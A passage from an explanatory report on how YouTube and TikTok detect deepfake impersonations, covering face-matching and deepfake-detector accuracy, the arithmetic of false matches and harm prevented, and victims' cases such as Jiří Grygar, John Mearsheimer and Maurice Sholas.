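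- **Enrolment:** how many people the tool protects, preferably by country and occupation. TikTok has not revealed how many creators joined its July test, and YouTube has not revealed the size of its March pilot.
- **Missed fakes:** what share of the known fakes of enrolled people the tool fails to find.
- **Approval rate:** what share of removal requests the company grants, with separate figures for scams, sexual images and political videos.
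- **Time to removal:** how long a fake stays online after its upload. Counting only from the complaint would leave out the time it took the victim to find the video.
- **Successful disputes:** how many likeness claims uploaders dispute, and how often they win on each ground.

The approval rate is easy to misread by itself. A company could approve 95% of requests because its reviewers sympathise with victims, or because people report only the most obvious scams. TikTok says it has identified and categorised more than 5 billion videos since 2023, but that figure is even less useful here because it doesn't show how many imitated a real person without consent.

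YouTube already publishes the number of Content ID claims and disputes and how the disputes end, so it could probably publish the same figures for likeness claims without much difficulty. The share of missed fakes is harder to measure because YouTube cannot count videos it has failed to detect. Someone would have to run the matcher on videos whose origins and subjects they already knew.

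## Laboratory tests of face, voice and deepfake detection

Researchers have often tested the main components of likeness detection on recordings of known origin, though using software from other companies or universities. Face matching does very well in these tests. Deepfake detectors often score highly on the fakes their developers chose but do little better than guessing on fakes from elsewhere.

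### How software matches a face

Face recognition software first finds a face in an image and aligns it to a standard position. A neural network then turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers describing the face. Developers train the network so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. YouTube's likeness template is probably one or more such embeddings.

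The software compares two faces by calculating a similarity score from their embeddings, and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example in which the three most similar people in a database score 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626. With a threshold of 3.0, the software returns only the first candidate. Lowering the threshold to 2.9 would add the second, who might be the right person in a bad photograph or a stranger with a similar face.

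A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses, which are pictures of the same person that score too low. A miss rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the false-match rate.

### How often face matching fails

NIST tests face recognition algorithms from companies and universities around the world. In its one-to-one tests, an algorithm compares two pictures, as a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. In its one-to-many tests, an algorithm searches a large database for one face. This is closer to likeness detection, which must compare the faces in each new upload with those of everyone who has enrolled.

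One of the leading algorithms in the one-to-many test, from the Japanese company NEC, had a miss rate of 0.15%, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The best software has probably improved since, because companies keep submitting new versions. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that its algorithm was among the top performers in the latest round.

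Less successful software is also quite accurate. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports on a newcomer whose best placing in the one-to-one test was 112th, among more than 350 algorithms. It missed about 1.1% of genuine matches at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million comparisons. (Even a rate that low can produce many false matches over billions of comparisons.)

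Grother demonstrated one-to-many search by adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people and searching for it with other photographs of his face. In the 2026 version, the software ranked him first, with a high score, even when the search photograph was a full profile taken ten years after the portrait. Some other photographs produced weak matches or none. The demonstration shows how much variation current software can handle, but a test on one person can't give an error rate.

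Grother says a face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent, leading one, the person is in the database, the reference picture is not too old, and the search image is reasonably clear and unmanipulated. A deepfake fails the last condition by definition. A convincing fake should still match, but a poor face swap might look like a mix of two people, and NIST's error rates for genuine photographs do not measure how often a matcher would miss it.

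### Poor images

Blur, shadow, compression, an unusual expression or a turned head can make matching harder. Poor images cause false matches as well as misses. In one of Grother's examples, an image of 32 by 24 pixels got a high match score with a picture of someone else. A system that checks tiny faces in the background of a crowd scene could therefore fill an enrolled person's review queue with images of strangers.

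ROC (2024), an American face recognition company, reports that several algorithms can match a frontal photo to a side view about 95% of the time in a database of 1.6 million people. It notes that the photos were police mugshots, which are taken under more controlled conditions than ordinary photos.

NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)* found face recognition "much more difficult" in video of people who are not posing than in traditional portraits, but it tested algorithms from December 2015. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* describes a new round, planned for 2024, to measure whether software could correctly "identify or ignore" people in video. Ignoring people correctly matters a great deal for likeness detection because most uploads show nobody who has enrolled. Fake endorsements should be among the easier videos to match, since the supposed doctor usually faces the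 camera in good light.

### Demographic groups and twins

A single threshold can produce different error rates for different demographic groups. Grother reports that one algorithm, comparing pairs of different men aged 20 to 35, falsely matched about one pair in 24,000 when both men came from Eastern Europe, but as many as one in 1,550 when both came from West Africa. In his one-to-many example, with thresholds set to give one false alarm in 500 searches overall, the rate was one in 16 for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

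The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that false-match rates are often more than 100 times higher for the worst-served group than for the best-served one, but that the absolute difference in accuracy is often below 1%. That difference may be tolerable when a phone checks its owner's face. In likeness detection, even a small absolute difference would give some enrolled people many more false matches to sort through and expose people who look like them to more mistaken claims.

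Face recognition fails most clearly on twins. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested one-to-one algorithms on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. They set a threshold that would falsely match one in 10,000 unrelated same-sex pairs. Five of the most accurate algorithms falsely matched more than 99% of identical-twin comparisons and 78% to 85% of same-sex fraternal-twin comparisons. Algorithms that were more accurate on ordinary mugshots were no better at telling twins apart. The researchers concluded that a threshold strict enough to separate twins would make the software miss too many genuine matches to be useful.

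Human review can correct some of these errors, depending on who does it. Grother notes that software is far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, while people may do better with twins and with faces they know well. This helps in YouTube's review queue, where an enrolled person can easily tell her own face from her sister's. A YouTube employee comparing a reported video with a screenshot from the enrolled person's selfie has a much harder task.

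### What a detector's score means

A face match leaves open whether the video is AI-made. A deepfake detector gives each video a score, with a higher score meaning that it is more likely to be fake. Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance as the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve shows how the share of fakes caught rises with the share of real videos wrongly flagged as the threshold becomes more lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real video:

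AUC = P(score of a fake > score of a real video)

Suppose a detector gives two fakes scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two real videos scores of 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a fake with a real video, and the fake scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The AUC summarizes a detector's performance across every possible threshold, but a platform has to choose one. It may be unable to accept a threshold that wrongly flags one real video in five, however many fakes that threshold catches. The share of fakes caught at a fixed, low false-alarm rate is therefore a more useful measure.

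### Fakes collected online

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material that people had encountered. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024, mostly from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free service for checking suspected deepfakes. The collection covered 88 websites and 52 languages. A team labelled each item by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of manipulation.

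The researchers then ran freely available detectors without retraining them. The table compares each detector's AUC on its developers' test data with its AUC on the new collection.

| Detector | Type | Developers' test data | Fakes from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 |
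| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Chandra and colleagues describe this as an average fall of 50% for video and 48% for audio, although the video scores in the table show a fall of about 41%. These percentages understate the loss. Guessing scores 0.5, so a detector that drops by half, from 1 to 0.5, can no longer tell fakes from real recordings.

Commercial detectors did better. The researchers tested 22 models from seven suppliers, and the best video model was right 78% of the time. No commercial model reached 90% accuracy. The researchers considered that a minimum for trained human analysts because their own labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items.

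These results probably understate how well detectors would do on ordinary uploads, since people tended to submit recordings they found hard to judge. But likeness detection is also likely to face difficult cases, because scammers want fakes that viewers can't easily spot. Detectors' accuracy was 31% lower on videos that mixed real and fake faces, probably because most are designed for videos that are either entirely real or entirely fake.

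### Tests on current generators

Video generators have improved a lot since 2024. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on videos from nine recent generators, including Seedance 2.0, Kling and Runway. They gave each generator the first frame and a description of real clips, 1,830 in all, showing events such as wars, disasters and rocket launches. This produced 16,056 fakes, each starting with the same image as a real clip.

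Seven conventional detectors had scored AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 in earlier public tests. On the new clips, their average AUC was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real clips, they caught on average 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, about as many as flagging 5% of all clips at random would catch.

General-purpose AI models were only somewhat better. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 63% when Liang and colleagues averaged its accuracy on real clips with its accuracy on fake ones. People recognised only 41% of the Seedance clips as fake. The study used silent crisis scenes, so its exact figures don't apply to videos of a talking doctor, whose lips and voice give a detector more to examine.

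Newly trained detectors can do far better. *EA-Swin* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.999 for its detector on generators represented in the training data, including Veo 3 and Sora 2. An older method, D3, was right only about half the time on the same test. *EA-Swin* also reports that its detector outperformed earlier ones on generators outside the training data.

*VICA* (2026), published in November, reports an average AUC of 0.947 for its best detector across 20 open-source generators. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector's balanced accuracy was 85.25%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real videos correctly passed, which here is 95%. The share of fakes caught was therefore:

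(2 × 85.25%) − 95% = 75.5%

So even a very good AUC left about a quarter of the fakes undetected, while one real video in 20 was wrongly flagged.

When Chandra and colleagues retrained GenConViT on part of their collection, its AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.82, so the poor results of older detectors don't show that the task is impossible. Detectors struggle largely because they learn the traces left by particular generators, and new generators leave different ones. A platform could retrain its detector continually, but it would first need examples from each new generator, which scammers could use in the meantime. Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting deepfakes, said in July 2026 that deepfakes were evading tools he had created, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

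### Voices

A voice matcher works much like a face matcher. It converts speech into an embedding and compares that with a reference to help show whose voice it is. A clone detector tries to tell whether a machine produced the sound. A good clone could score high on the voice matcher because it sounds like the right person, but a clone detector might still identify it as synthetic.

Chandra and colleagues tested clone detectors on four-second clips, the limit for some of the software. The three audio detectors were right 82% to 86% of the time after retraining on the new collection, and the best commercial model was right 89% of the time. These figures may be too high because the labels depended partly on the same kind of software being tested. When the labellers could not trace a recording to its source, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial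 detectors agreed.

The retrained detectors were about 7% less accurate for languages other than English. Background noise reduced their accuracy by about 8%, and music reduced it by about 18%. Music also made them miss more fakes, a serious weakness because people who make deepfakes often add it. YouTube's new search for imitated singing voices must handle music in nearly every upload, though software designed for singing may do this better than these speech detectors.

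Speakers should also be harder to identify in short or noisy clips, which contain less clean speech. But clone detection scores don't measure how much harder, because identifying a speaker is a different task.

Skilled human impersonators also complicate detection. For a 2018 video, the comedian Jordan Peele imitated Barack Obama's voice himself and used AI to alter the picture. A clone detector would correctly classify the audio as human, even though the video is a deepfake. Chandra and colleagues write that they could not reliably tell a highly skilled impersonator from an AI voice by listening.

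### Detectors that learn one person

Some detectors learn how a particular person looks, moves or speaks. Suppose a scammer takes a genuine interview with a doctor and changes only her mouth to fit new words. The face matcher will correctly identify her, because most of the face is hers, but a person-specific detector compares how the mouth moves in the clip with how it moves in genuine footage of her. Other versions analyze her expressions as she speaks, or how she pronounces individual sounds.

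Such a detector's main advantage is that it does not have to recognise the traces of every generator. A new generator may leave no familiar flaws in the image and still fail to reproduce the doctor's habits. NIST has found a similar pattern with morphs, pictures that blend two people's faces to deceive passport offices. Grother says software that examines a morph alone may fail on an unfamiliar morphing method. Comparing the morph with a new picture of the passport holder works more generally, but requires someone to take that picture.

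People supply some reference material to a likeness tool when they enrol, and how much the tool needs depends on the method. *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025) notes that earlier identity-based techniques required a separate model for each individual, and proposes looking for unnatural changes in facial measurements without any reference material. *Guard Me If You Know Me* (2025) still focuses on one person but needs only a few genuine pictures. Its test set contains 80,080 still images made with 14 manipulation methods, but only 22 target identities, so it is a small test of how the method would work for millions of people. Still images also contain no information about how someone moves.

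Separating a person's habits from the shape of their face remains difficult. *MOTIF* (2026), a recent study of person-specific detection, suggests that fitting a 3D face model consistently across a whole clip would help, and that researchers should look beyond the mouth. A platform would also have to decide what to do when someone's behaviour changes. A stroke, new teeth or a comic role could make genuine footage look unusual. An authorised AI dub would also appear abnormal, since the lip movements would not be the speaker's own.

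People with little footage online, such as François Marquis, would probably benefit least from person-specific detection, because a selfie video may be too short for a detector to learn how they move.

### Compression and deliberate alteration

Each time someone downloads and reposts a video, compression can remove fine details that a detector relies on. Liang and colleagues simulated how videos change as people share them on social media. Five versions of detectors specially trained to find AI video caught an average of 46.0% of fakes before the simulated changes and 1.4% after the full set. A scammer might therefore evade a detector unintentionally by reposting someone else's copy.

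Re-recording a video from a screen, or a voice through a loudspeaker, would probably cause similar problems because it adds distortions and hides some of the traces that detectors rely on. Deliberate changes can also prevent detection. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test by the identity-verification company Sumsub in which simple changes in quality defeated most open-source detectors.

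Severe compression also harms face matching, but a face can stay recognisable under far more compression than it takes to erase the small flaws left by a generator. An impersonator has to keep the target recognisable to viewers but has no reason to keep any sign of AI. The target's face also stays much the same when a new generator comes out. Software can therefore find a known face far more reliably than it can tell whether that face is AI-made.

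Face matching is more reliable than deepfake detection, but these scores don't measure exactly how much more. NEC's 0.15% miss rate comes from searches for genuine faces in an official test, while the best commercial video detector's 22% error rate comes from recordings that people had already found suspicious. Testing both kinds of software on the same uploads would compare them more fairly.

### Why these scores cannot predict a platform's performance

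YouTube and TikTok have not disclosed which models their likeness tools use, where they set the thresholds or how many frames they examine. YouTube also has not explained how much its tool relies on a deepfake detector before showing someone a match. YouTube warns that people may see genuine clips of themselves, which suggests that any such filter is lenient, imperfect or both.

A platform's system could be better than the ones researchers have tested. The platform gets each file before compressing it, can see which account uploaded it and can learn from millions of past decisions. But it has to process a huge number of videos quickly, so it might use a model that needs less computation than a laboratory's, or examine fewer frames.

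Even a published laboratory score would be a weak guide to how well a detector handles new fakes. Liang and colleagues compared six detectors' rankings on an earlier public test with their rankings on the new clips. The correlation was only 0.26, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. The top detector on the earlier test narrowly stayed first, but the runner-up fell to last.

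Platforms have some reason to keep technical details secret. Chandra and colleagues restrict access to their collection because impersonators could use it to practise evading detectors. But a platform could publish its miss rate on a hidden set of known fakes without revealing how its software works.

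## The arithmetic of scanning every upload

Simple arithmetic shows how low a platform's error rates would have to be for likeness detection to work, even without knowing the real rates. The calculations below cover false matches, wrong flags from a deepfake detector, and the share of harm that the whole process prevents. Inputs without a cited source are illustrative, so the results show which quantities matter most, not their true values.

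### How many false matches to expect

If a likeness tool compares every uploaded face with every template, the expected number of false matches per day is:

videos × faces per video × enrolled people × false-match rate per comparison

Suppose people upload 10 million videos a day with two faces in each, one million people have enrolled, and the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a billion:

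10,000,000 × 2 × 1,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 20,000

That is about seven false matches a year for each enrolled person, which is easy to review. A rate of one in a million would be strict enough for a border gate, but this platform would make 20 trillion comparisons a day. At that rate, each person would get 20 false matches a day, and many would probably stop checking.

The real number of uploads is higher, at over 20 million a day on average according to YouTube, a figure that Tubefilter (2025) dates to April 2025. That would double the result to 40,000 false matches a day, or about 15 per enrolled person a year. Uploads may have risen since. YouTube counted over 20 billion videos on the site that April, and the research firm Omdia counted 29 billion by December, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). If the two totals are comparable, people uploaded well over 30 million videos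 a day between April and December.

A false-match rate of one in a billion is achievable. London's Metropolitan Police use cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. The deployments listed in the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) for January to August 2026 total about 4 million faces and 13 confirmed false alerts. A typical watchlist had about 17,600 people, so there was roughly one false alert per 5 billion comparisons. But the police cannot count the wanted people the cameras failed to recognise, so the record doesn't show how many misses came with so few false alerts.

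### Why enrolling everyone requires a stricter threshold

The number of false matches each enrolled person receives does not depend on how many others enrol. What rises is the chance that a face in someone's video will match a stranger. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the formula, where *r* is the false-match rate and *N* is the number of people enrolled:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

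If the false-match rate *r* is one in a billion and one million people are enrolled, each face has a 0.1% chance of a false match. With a billion enrolled, the chance is 63%, so most faces in holiday videos would be sent to a stranger for review. To return to 0.1%, the platform would need a false-match rate of one in a trillion, and a threshold that strict would miss more fakes. NIST notes that some algorithms avoid this problem by keeping false matches constant as the database grows.

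The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely for every pair of people, which isn't true of relatives. If an enrolled singer's identical twin posts a video every day, the software will probably match nearly all of them to the singer, producing about 365 false matches a year instead of 15. The average error rate across the platform would barely change, so the platform could truthfully report a tiny rate while the twin faced a possible claim on every upload.

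Unrelated lookalikes cause a similar problem, and a larger database is more likely to contain a close one. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues searched sets of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 police photographs for a given suspect's closest lookalike, then put that person's picture in a photo line-up (*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, 2026). Witnesses were more likely to pick the lookalike, and more confident in doing so, when the picture came from a larger set. Larger databases could therefore make human review less reliable while the software sends reviewers more false matches.

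These errors also affect some groups more than others. Argueta and colleagues note that doubling the number of men in a database makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women. Eight of the ten false alerts in an earlier Metropolitan Police report involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, though the force said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant.

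Adding voice matching, as YouTube has begun to do for singers, could raise or lower the number of false matches. If the tool flags a video when either the face or the voice matches, it will produce false matches from both. If it requires both to match, false matches become much rarer, but it will miss a fake that copies only one.

The same arithmetic applies to old videos, which YouTube's tool does not scan. At one false match in a billion, searching all 29 billion videos for a newly enrolled person would produce about 58 false matches, which is manageable. The amount of computing is a bigger obstacle. For a million people, the search would take as many comparisons as four years of scanning new uploads at 20 million a day. But Advanced Television reports that the most-watched 1% of videos account for 91% of viewing time. Searching only those would take about as many comparisons as two weeks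 of scanning new uploads and find many of the fakes that had reached the largest audiences.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a well-known person has 1,000 correct face matches, of which 20 are unauthorised fakes and 980 are genuine videos. A deepfake detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine videos:

- Fakes flagged: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- Genuine videos flagged: 980 × 0.05 = 49
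- Share of flags that are right: 18 ÷ (18 + 49) = 27%

Most of the flags are wrong because genuine videos outnumber fakes by 49 to 1. The assumed 90% detection rate is also optimistic, since the best detector in *VICA* caught only about 75% of the fakes at the same false-alarm rate.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, give the general formula. If *p* is the share of videos that are fake, *c* the share of fakes the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine videos it wrongly flags, then:

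share of flags that are right = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In one example, 1% of videos are fake, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of genuine videos. About 48% of the videos it flags are fake. If only 0.1% of all videos were fake, that share would fall to about 8%.

The result is very different for someone who rarely appears on video. The table shows the first detector's results for three people, using its 90% and 5% rates.

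| Person | Face matches | Fakes | Fakes flagged | Genuine videos flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity whom scammers often imitate | 1,000 | 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Celebrity whom scammers seldom imitate | 1,000 | 2 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3% |
| Doctor who rarely appears on video | 40 | 20 | 18 | 1 | 95% |

A platform could therefore reasonably act faster on a flagged video of the doctor than on one of a celebrity or a prime minister.

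For the celebrity in the first row, a detector that caught every fake would raise the share of correct flags only from 27% to 29%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 65%. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found a similar effect in tests of AI-image detectors. With 1% of images fake, 57% of one detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% for a system that combined several detectors. The combined system did worse because its false-alarm rate was 9.4 times higher.

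Whether 27% is good enough depends on what the platform does with flagged videos. If it sent them to the celebrity for review, the celebrity could watch 67 videos instead of 1,000 and would miss two fakes. If it blocked them all automatically, it would remove 18 fakes and 49 genuine videos. Jia and colleagues similarly write that a detector's score may be enough to prioritise review but "far too weak for a public accusation".

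If YouTube ran this detector on all 20 million daily uploads before matching any faces, it would wrongly flag about a million videos a day. Matching faces first greatly reduces that number because the detector then checks far fewer videos.

In these figures, every AI-made video is still unauthorised. YouTube said in its annual letter for 2026 that more than a million channels a day had used its AI creation tools in December, so plenty of AI-made video comes from people using the technology openly. Suppose 100 of the celebrity's 980 other matches are AI dubs she approved or parodies that the rules allow. The detector correctly flags 90 of these as AI-made. It also flags the 18 unauthorised fakes and, wrongly, 44 genuine videos. Only 12% of the flagged videos should now come down. Even a perfect detector would raise that only to 17%, since it would flag all 100 permitted videos.

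### How much harm removal prevents

Even an accurate tool prevents harm only if it covers the right platform and person, and if removal comes early enough. The share of harm prevented is the product of five factors:

share on scanned platforms × share affecting enrolled people × share detected × share removed × share still to come at removal

With illustrative values, this gives:

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.042, or about 4%

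Together, these values leave about 96% of the harm in place, though none looks terrible by itself. The next table shows the effect of improving one factor at a time.

| Factor | Starting value | Harm prevented if it rises by 10 points | Harm prevented if it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On scanned platforms | 50% | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| Affecting enrolled people | 30% | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Detected | 80% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
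| Removed | 70% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Still to come at removal | 50% | 5.0% | 8.4% |

Raising enrolment would help most here because it starts lowest. Perfect detection would add only about one percentage point, so a company that spent its whole budget on a better matcher would be working on the factor with the least room to improve.

The factors can affect one another. If mass enrolment tripled the enrolled share to 90% but a stricter threshold cut detection from 80% to 60%, the tool would prevent 9.5% of the harm, more than twice the original figure. In this example, the gain from wider enrolment outweighs the extra misses.

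Each factor also has to be a share of harm, not of videos or people. A tool that finds 80% of fakes may prevent little harm if the 20% it misses have nearly all the viewers. Enrolling 30% of adults would not cover 30% of the harm if scammers mostly imitate the other 70%.

Nobody has measured most of these values for likeness detection, so the total could be far from 4%. Fairly pessimistic inputs of 30%, 5%, 50%, 50% and 20% give less than 0.1%. Optimistic inputs of 80%, 60%, 95%, 90% and 70% give 29%.

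### How much harm is still to come

The last factor has the best evidence, though that evidence comes from other kinds of content. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) studied Facebook posts by American news publishers around the Capitol riot of January 2021. In normal times, posts received 90% of their likes, shares and comments within 30 hours. Half of the removed posts were down within about 21 hours, but the removals prevented only 21% of predicted engagement. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) later put the figure at 24–30% for news posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Using 25% instead of 50% in the five-factor product would halve the estimated share of harm prevented, from about 4% to 2%.

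Engagement is only a rough measure of harm. A scam does most of its damage when viewers pay, which may be days after they watch, while a fake sexual image can keep hurting someone for as long as it stays online. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes a stricter test for scams in calls and targeted messages. An attack would count as prevented only if the victim had not completed the harmful action, so a correct warning after the victim had paid would not count.

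Removal is often much slower than 21 hours. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long illegal content stayed up in 2024 from platforms' reports to a European Union database. The average was 286 days on YouTube and six days on TikTok, where fraud averaged 54 days. The YouTube figure is a poor guide to impersonation because more than 90% of YouTube's records concerned copyright.

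The researchers then simulated how illegal posts spread through a network based on Twitter. When removal took a day on average, it cut views of the posts by about 60%. When it took less than nine hours, it cut views by at least 95%, and when it took more than about 46 days, it made almost no difference.

Platforms often respond within a day of a complaint, so Truong and colleagues suggest that much of the delay comes before anyone reports the content. Likeness detection could shorten that part, but much of the advantage disappears if the match then waits a week for review.

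### Deterrence and displacement

The five-factor product assumes that impersonators carry on as before. But some may give up because likeness detection makes fakes less profitable (deterrence), and others may switch to another person, platform or method (displacement).

Suppose a supplement seller's fakes cost $10 each to make and earn $1,000 on average. For a fake of an enrolled person on a scanned platform, the last three factors apply, so detection prevents 28% of the harm (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5). If the seller's income falls by the same share, each fake still makes a profit of $710. A fake of someone who has not enrolled makes $990, so likeness detection gives this seller a much stronger reason to change targets than to quit.

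Let *P* be the share of harm that removal prevents, *d* the share that disappears because impersonators give up altogether, and *m* the share of prevented harm that reappears elsewhere. The overall reduction is:

*d* + (1 − *d*) × *P* × (1 − *m*)

If *P* is 4.2%, nobody gives up making fakes and half the prevented harm reappears elsewhere, the overall reduction is 2.1%. If deterrence also eliminates 5% of the harm, the reduction rises to 7%, mostly because people make fewer fakes. A modest deterrent effect could therefore reduce harm more than all the removals. But if nobody gives up and all the prevented harm reappears elsewhere, the overall reduction is zero.

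## What victims' cases and outside audits show

Victims, journalists and academics have recorded some of what platforms do not publish, such as how many fakes a person found, where they complained and how long the videos stayed up.

### Jiří Grygar's ten lectures

In early September 2026, a YouTube channel named "Dr. Jiří Grygar explains" began posting fake lectures about God, aliens and life after death. Grygar is a 90-year-old Czech astronomer known for popularising science. In *Falešný Jiří Grygar kázal na YouTube o Bohu a mimozemšťanech*, Slížek counted ten videos, which drew about 147,000 views in roughly five weeks. The channel's description claimed that Grygar had personally given permission.

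His son Lukáš, a journalist, found out when somebody sent him a link. He commented on several of the videos that the family did not consent, but got no answer. When he tried to report the channel, he found an option for reporting imitation of another channel but none for reporting the use of AI to imitate a person. He chose "legal issue" instead, attached links to genuine videos of his father, and received an automatic confirmation. He also filed a criminal complaint and asked his Facebook followers to report the channel. Czech Radio's news site iROZHLAS.cz (2026) publicised the fakes on 24 September, and Slížek's view count suggests the channel was still up about two weeks later.

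YouTube had accepted privacy complaints about AI imitations since June 2024, but when Lukáš Grygar needed to file one, he could not find the procedure from the reporting menu.

Likeness detection was also available. *How to protect yourself from YouTube deepfakes* (Okumoko, 2026) had reported in May that anyone with a channel could now sign up, although YouTube does not offer the tool in every country. But few 90-year-olds will submit an ID and a selfie video to guard against a fake that doesn't exist yet. If Grygar had enrolled, the tool would have had a reasonable chance of detecting the videos, because they were new uploads that showed his face. Enrolling after the first video could still have helped with the later ones, because the channel released them one by one.

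However, YouTube's tool could have missed the fakes. Lukáš Grygar said that they made his father look 15 or 20 years younger, and that some resembled him much less than others. The voice was the most convincing part, but the tool did not yet search for speaking voices.

### John Mearsheimer's 43 channels

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, faced far more fakes. By February 2026 his office had found 43 YouTube channels with hundreds of AI-made videos of him, according to *US academic John Mearsheimer fights to purge his AI deepfakes*, an AFP report in Prothom Alo. One clip, with a Mandarin voiceover, had him claiming that American influence in Asia was weakening as China's grew. Mearsheimer (2026) wrote in *John Mearsheimer on His Fake AI Problem* that some of the fakes were good enough to fool people who knew him well.

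His office said that it could report a whole channel only if his name or picture appeared in the channel's title, description or avatar. For other channels, it had to file a separate request for each video, which took a dedicated employee. Meanwhile, new channels kept appearing, some under the name "Jhon Mearsheimer". YouTube eventually closed 41 of the 43 channels. The Star's *Whack-a-mole* (2026), another version of the AFP report, describes months of pressure from the office before the closures.

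A week later, the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es reported in *A network of 15 YouTube channels with over 200 deepfakes* (2026) that it had found 15 more channels, with over 200 fake Mearsheimer videos in Spanish. The channels were at most four months old and had more than 170,000 subscribers between them. Mearsheimer had known about fakes in English and Chinese but not about these. Including them raises the number of known channels from 43 to 58 and lowers the share his office had got closed from 95% to 71%.

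Likeness detection should be especially useful here, because a face search works the same way in every language. In most of the Spanish videos, the fake Mearsheimer wore the same clothes and sat in front of the same background. But Mearsheimer was only planning to start his own channel, and YouTube did not open the tool to most adults until May 2026, too late for this wave of videos.

The Spanish channels also show how fakes can serve their purpose before they are removed. While Maldita.es was investigating, four of the channels switched to clips about village life in Pakistan, where the network appeared to be based. Some of the new clips had replaced fakes at the same web addresses and kept the fakes' view counts. Rafael González, a specialist in the social effects of AI, told Maldita.es that the fakes had served to make the channels grow quickly, and that replacing them reduced the risk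 of complaints. In February the channels were not yet earning money on YouTube, but their owners already had the audience they wanted.

Two other public intellectuals described the same problem. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told AFP that his office often didn't notice fakes until they had been up for a while. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, said he had given up trying to get fakes of himself removed because more always appeared.

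### Maurice Sholas and the vitamin sellers

A friend sent Maurice Sholas, a doctor who treats children with disabilities in New Orleans, a TikTok video and asked whether it was him. The man in the video had Sholas's face, wore a lab coat with his name on it, and recommended a vitamin supplement that Sholas had never used. The sellers had taken the picture from one of his most popular videos. In AARP's *Deepfake Doctors*, a podcast on fraud, Sholas says they chose him because they were selling to Black Americans, who might trust a Black doctor more.

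He first wrote to the account that had posted the video. The sellers left it up but gave the face wrinkles and different teeth, which he took as an attempt to deny that it was him. He reported the account to TikTok, which did nothing. He then contacted a friend who presented the local television news. Her station sent a reporter, who contacted TikTok, and TikTok banned the account within hours.

By then the videos had spread to Instagram and X. Sholas says Instagram ignored him as well, even after he paid to have his account verified on his lawyer's advice. The accounts he complained about blocked him, so he had to ask other people whether the videos were still up. Public relations firms quoted him $9,000 to $20,000 to find the fakes and counter them, which he could not afford. After the television report, a friend's husband told him that he had bought the supplement because he thought Sholas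 was recommending it. Some of the fakes were still online in May 2026, according to Sullivan (2026), in *Criminals impersonate doctor with deepfake ads, sell supplements. Could you tell?*

TikTok did not confirm its first test of likeness detection until July 2026, too late to help Sholas. The tool might have found the first version of the video, but even a better matcher could not easily catch the later ones. A scammer who imitates a film star has to keep the star recognisable, but most people who saw the vitamin advertisement had probably never heard of Sholas. The sight of a middle-aged Black man in a lab coat persuaded them. The sellers could therefore keep altering his face until software no longer matched it, and they would lose few customers.

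### A call to Sharon Brightwell

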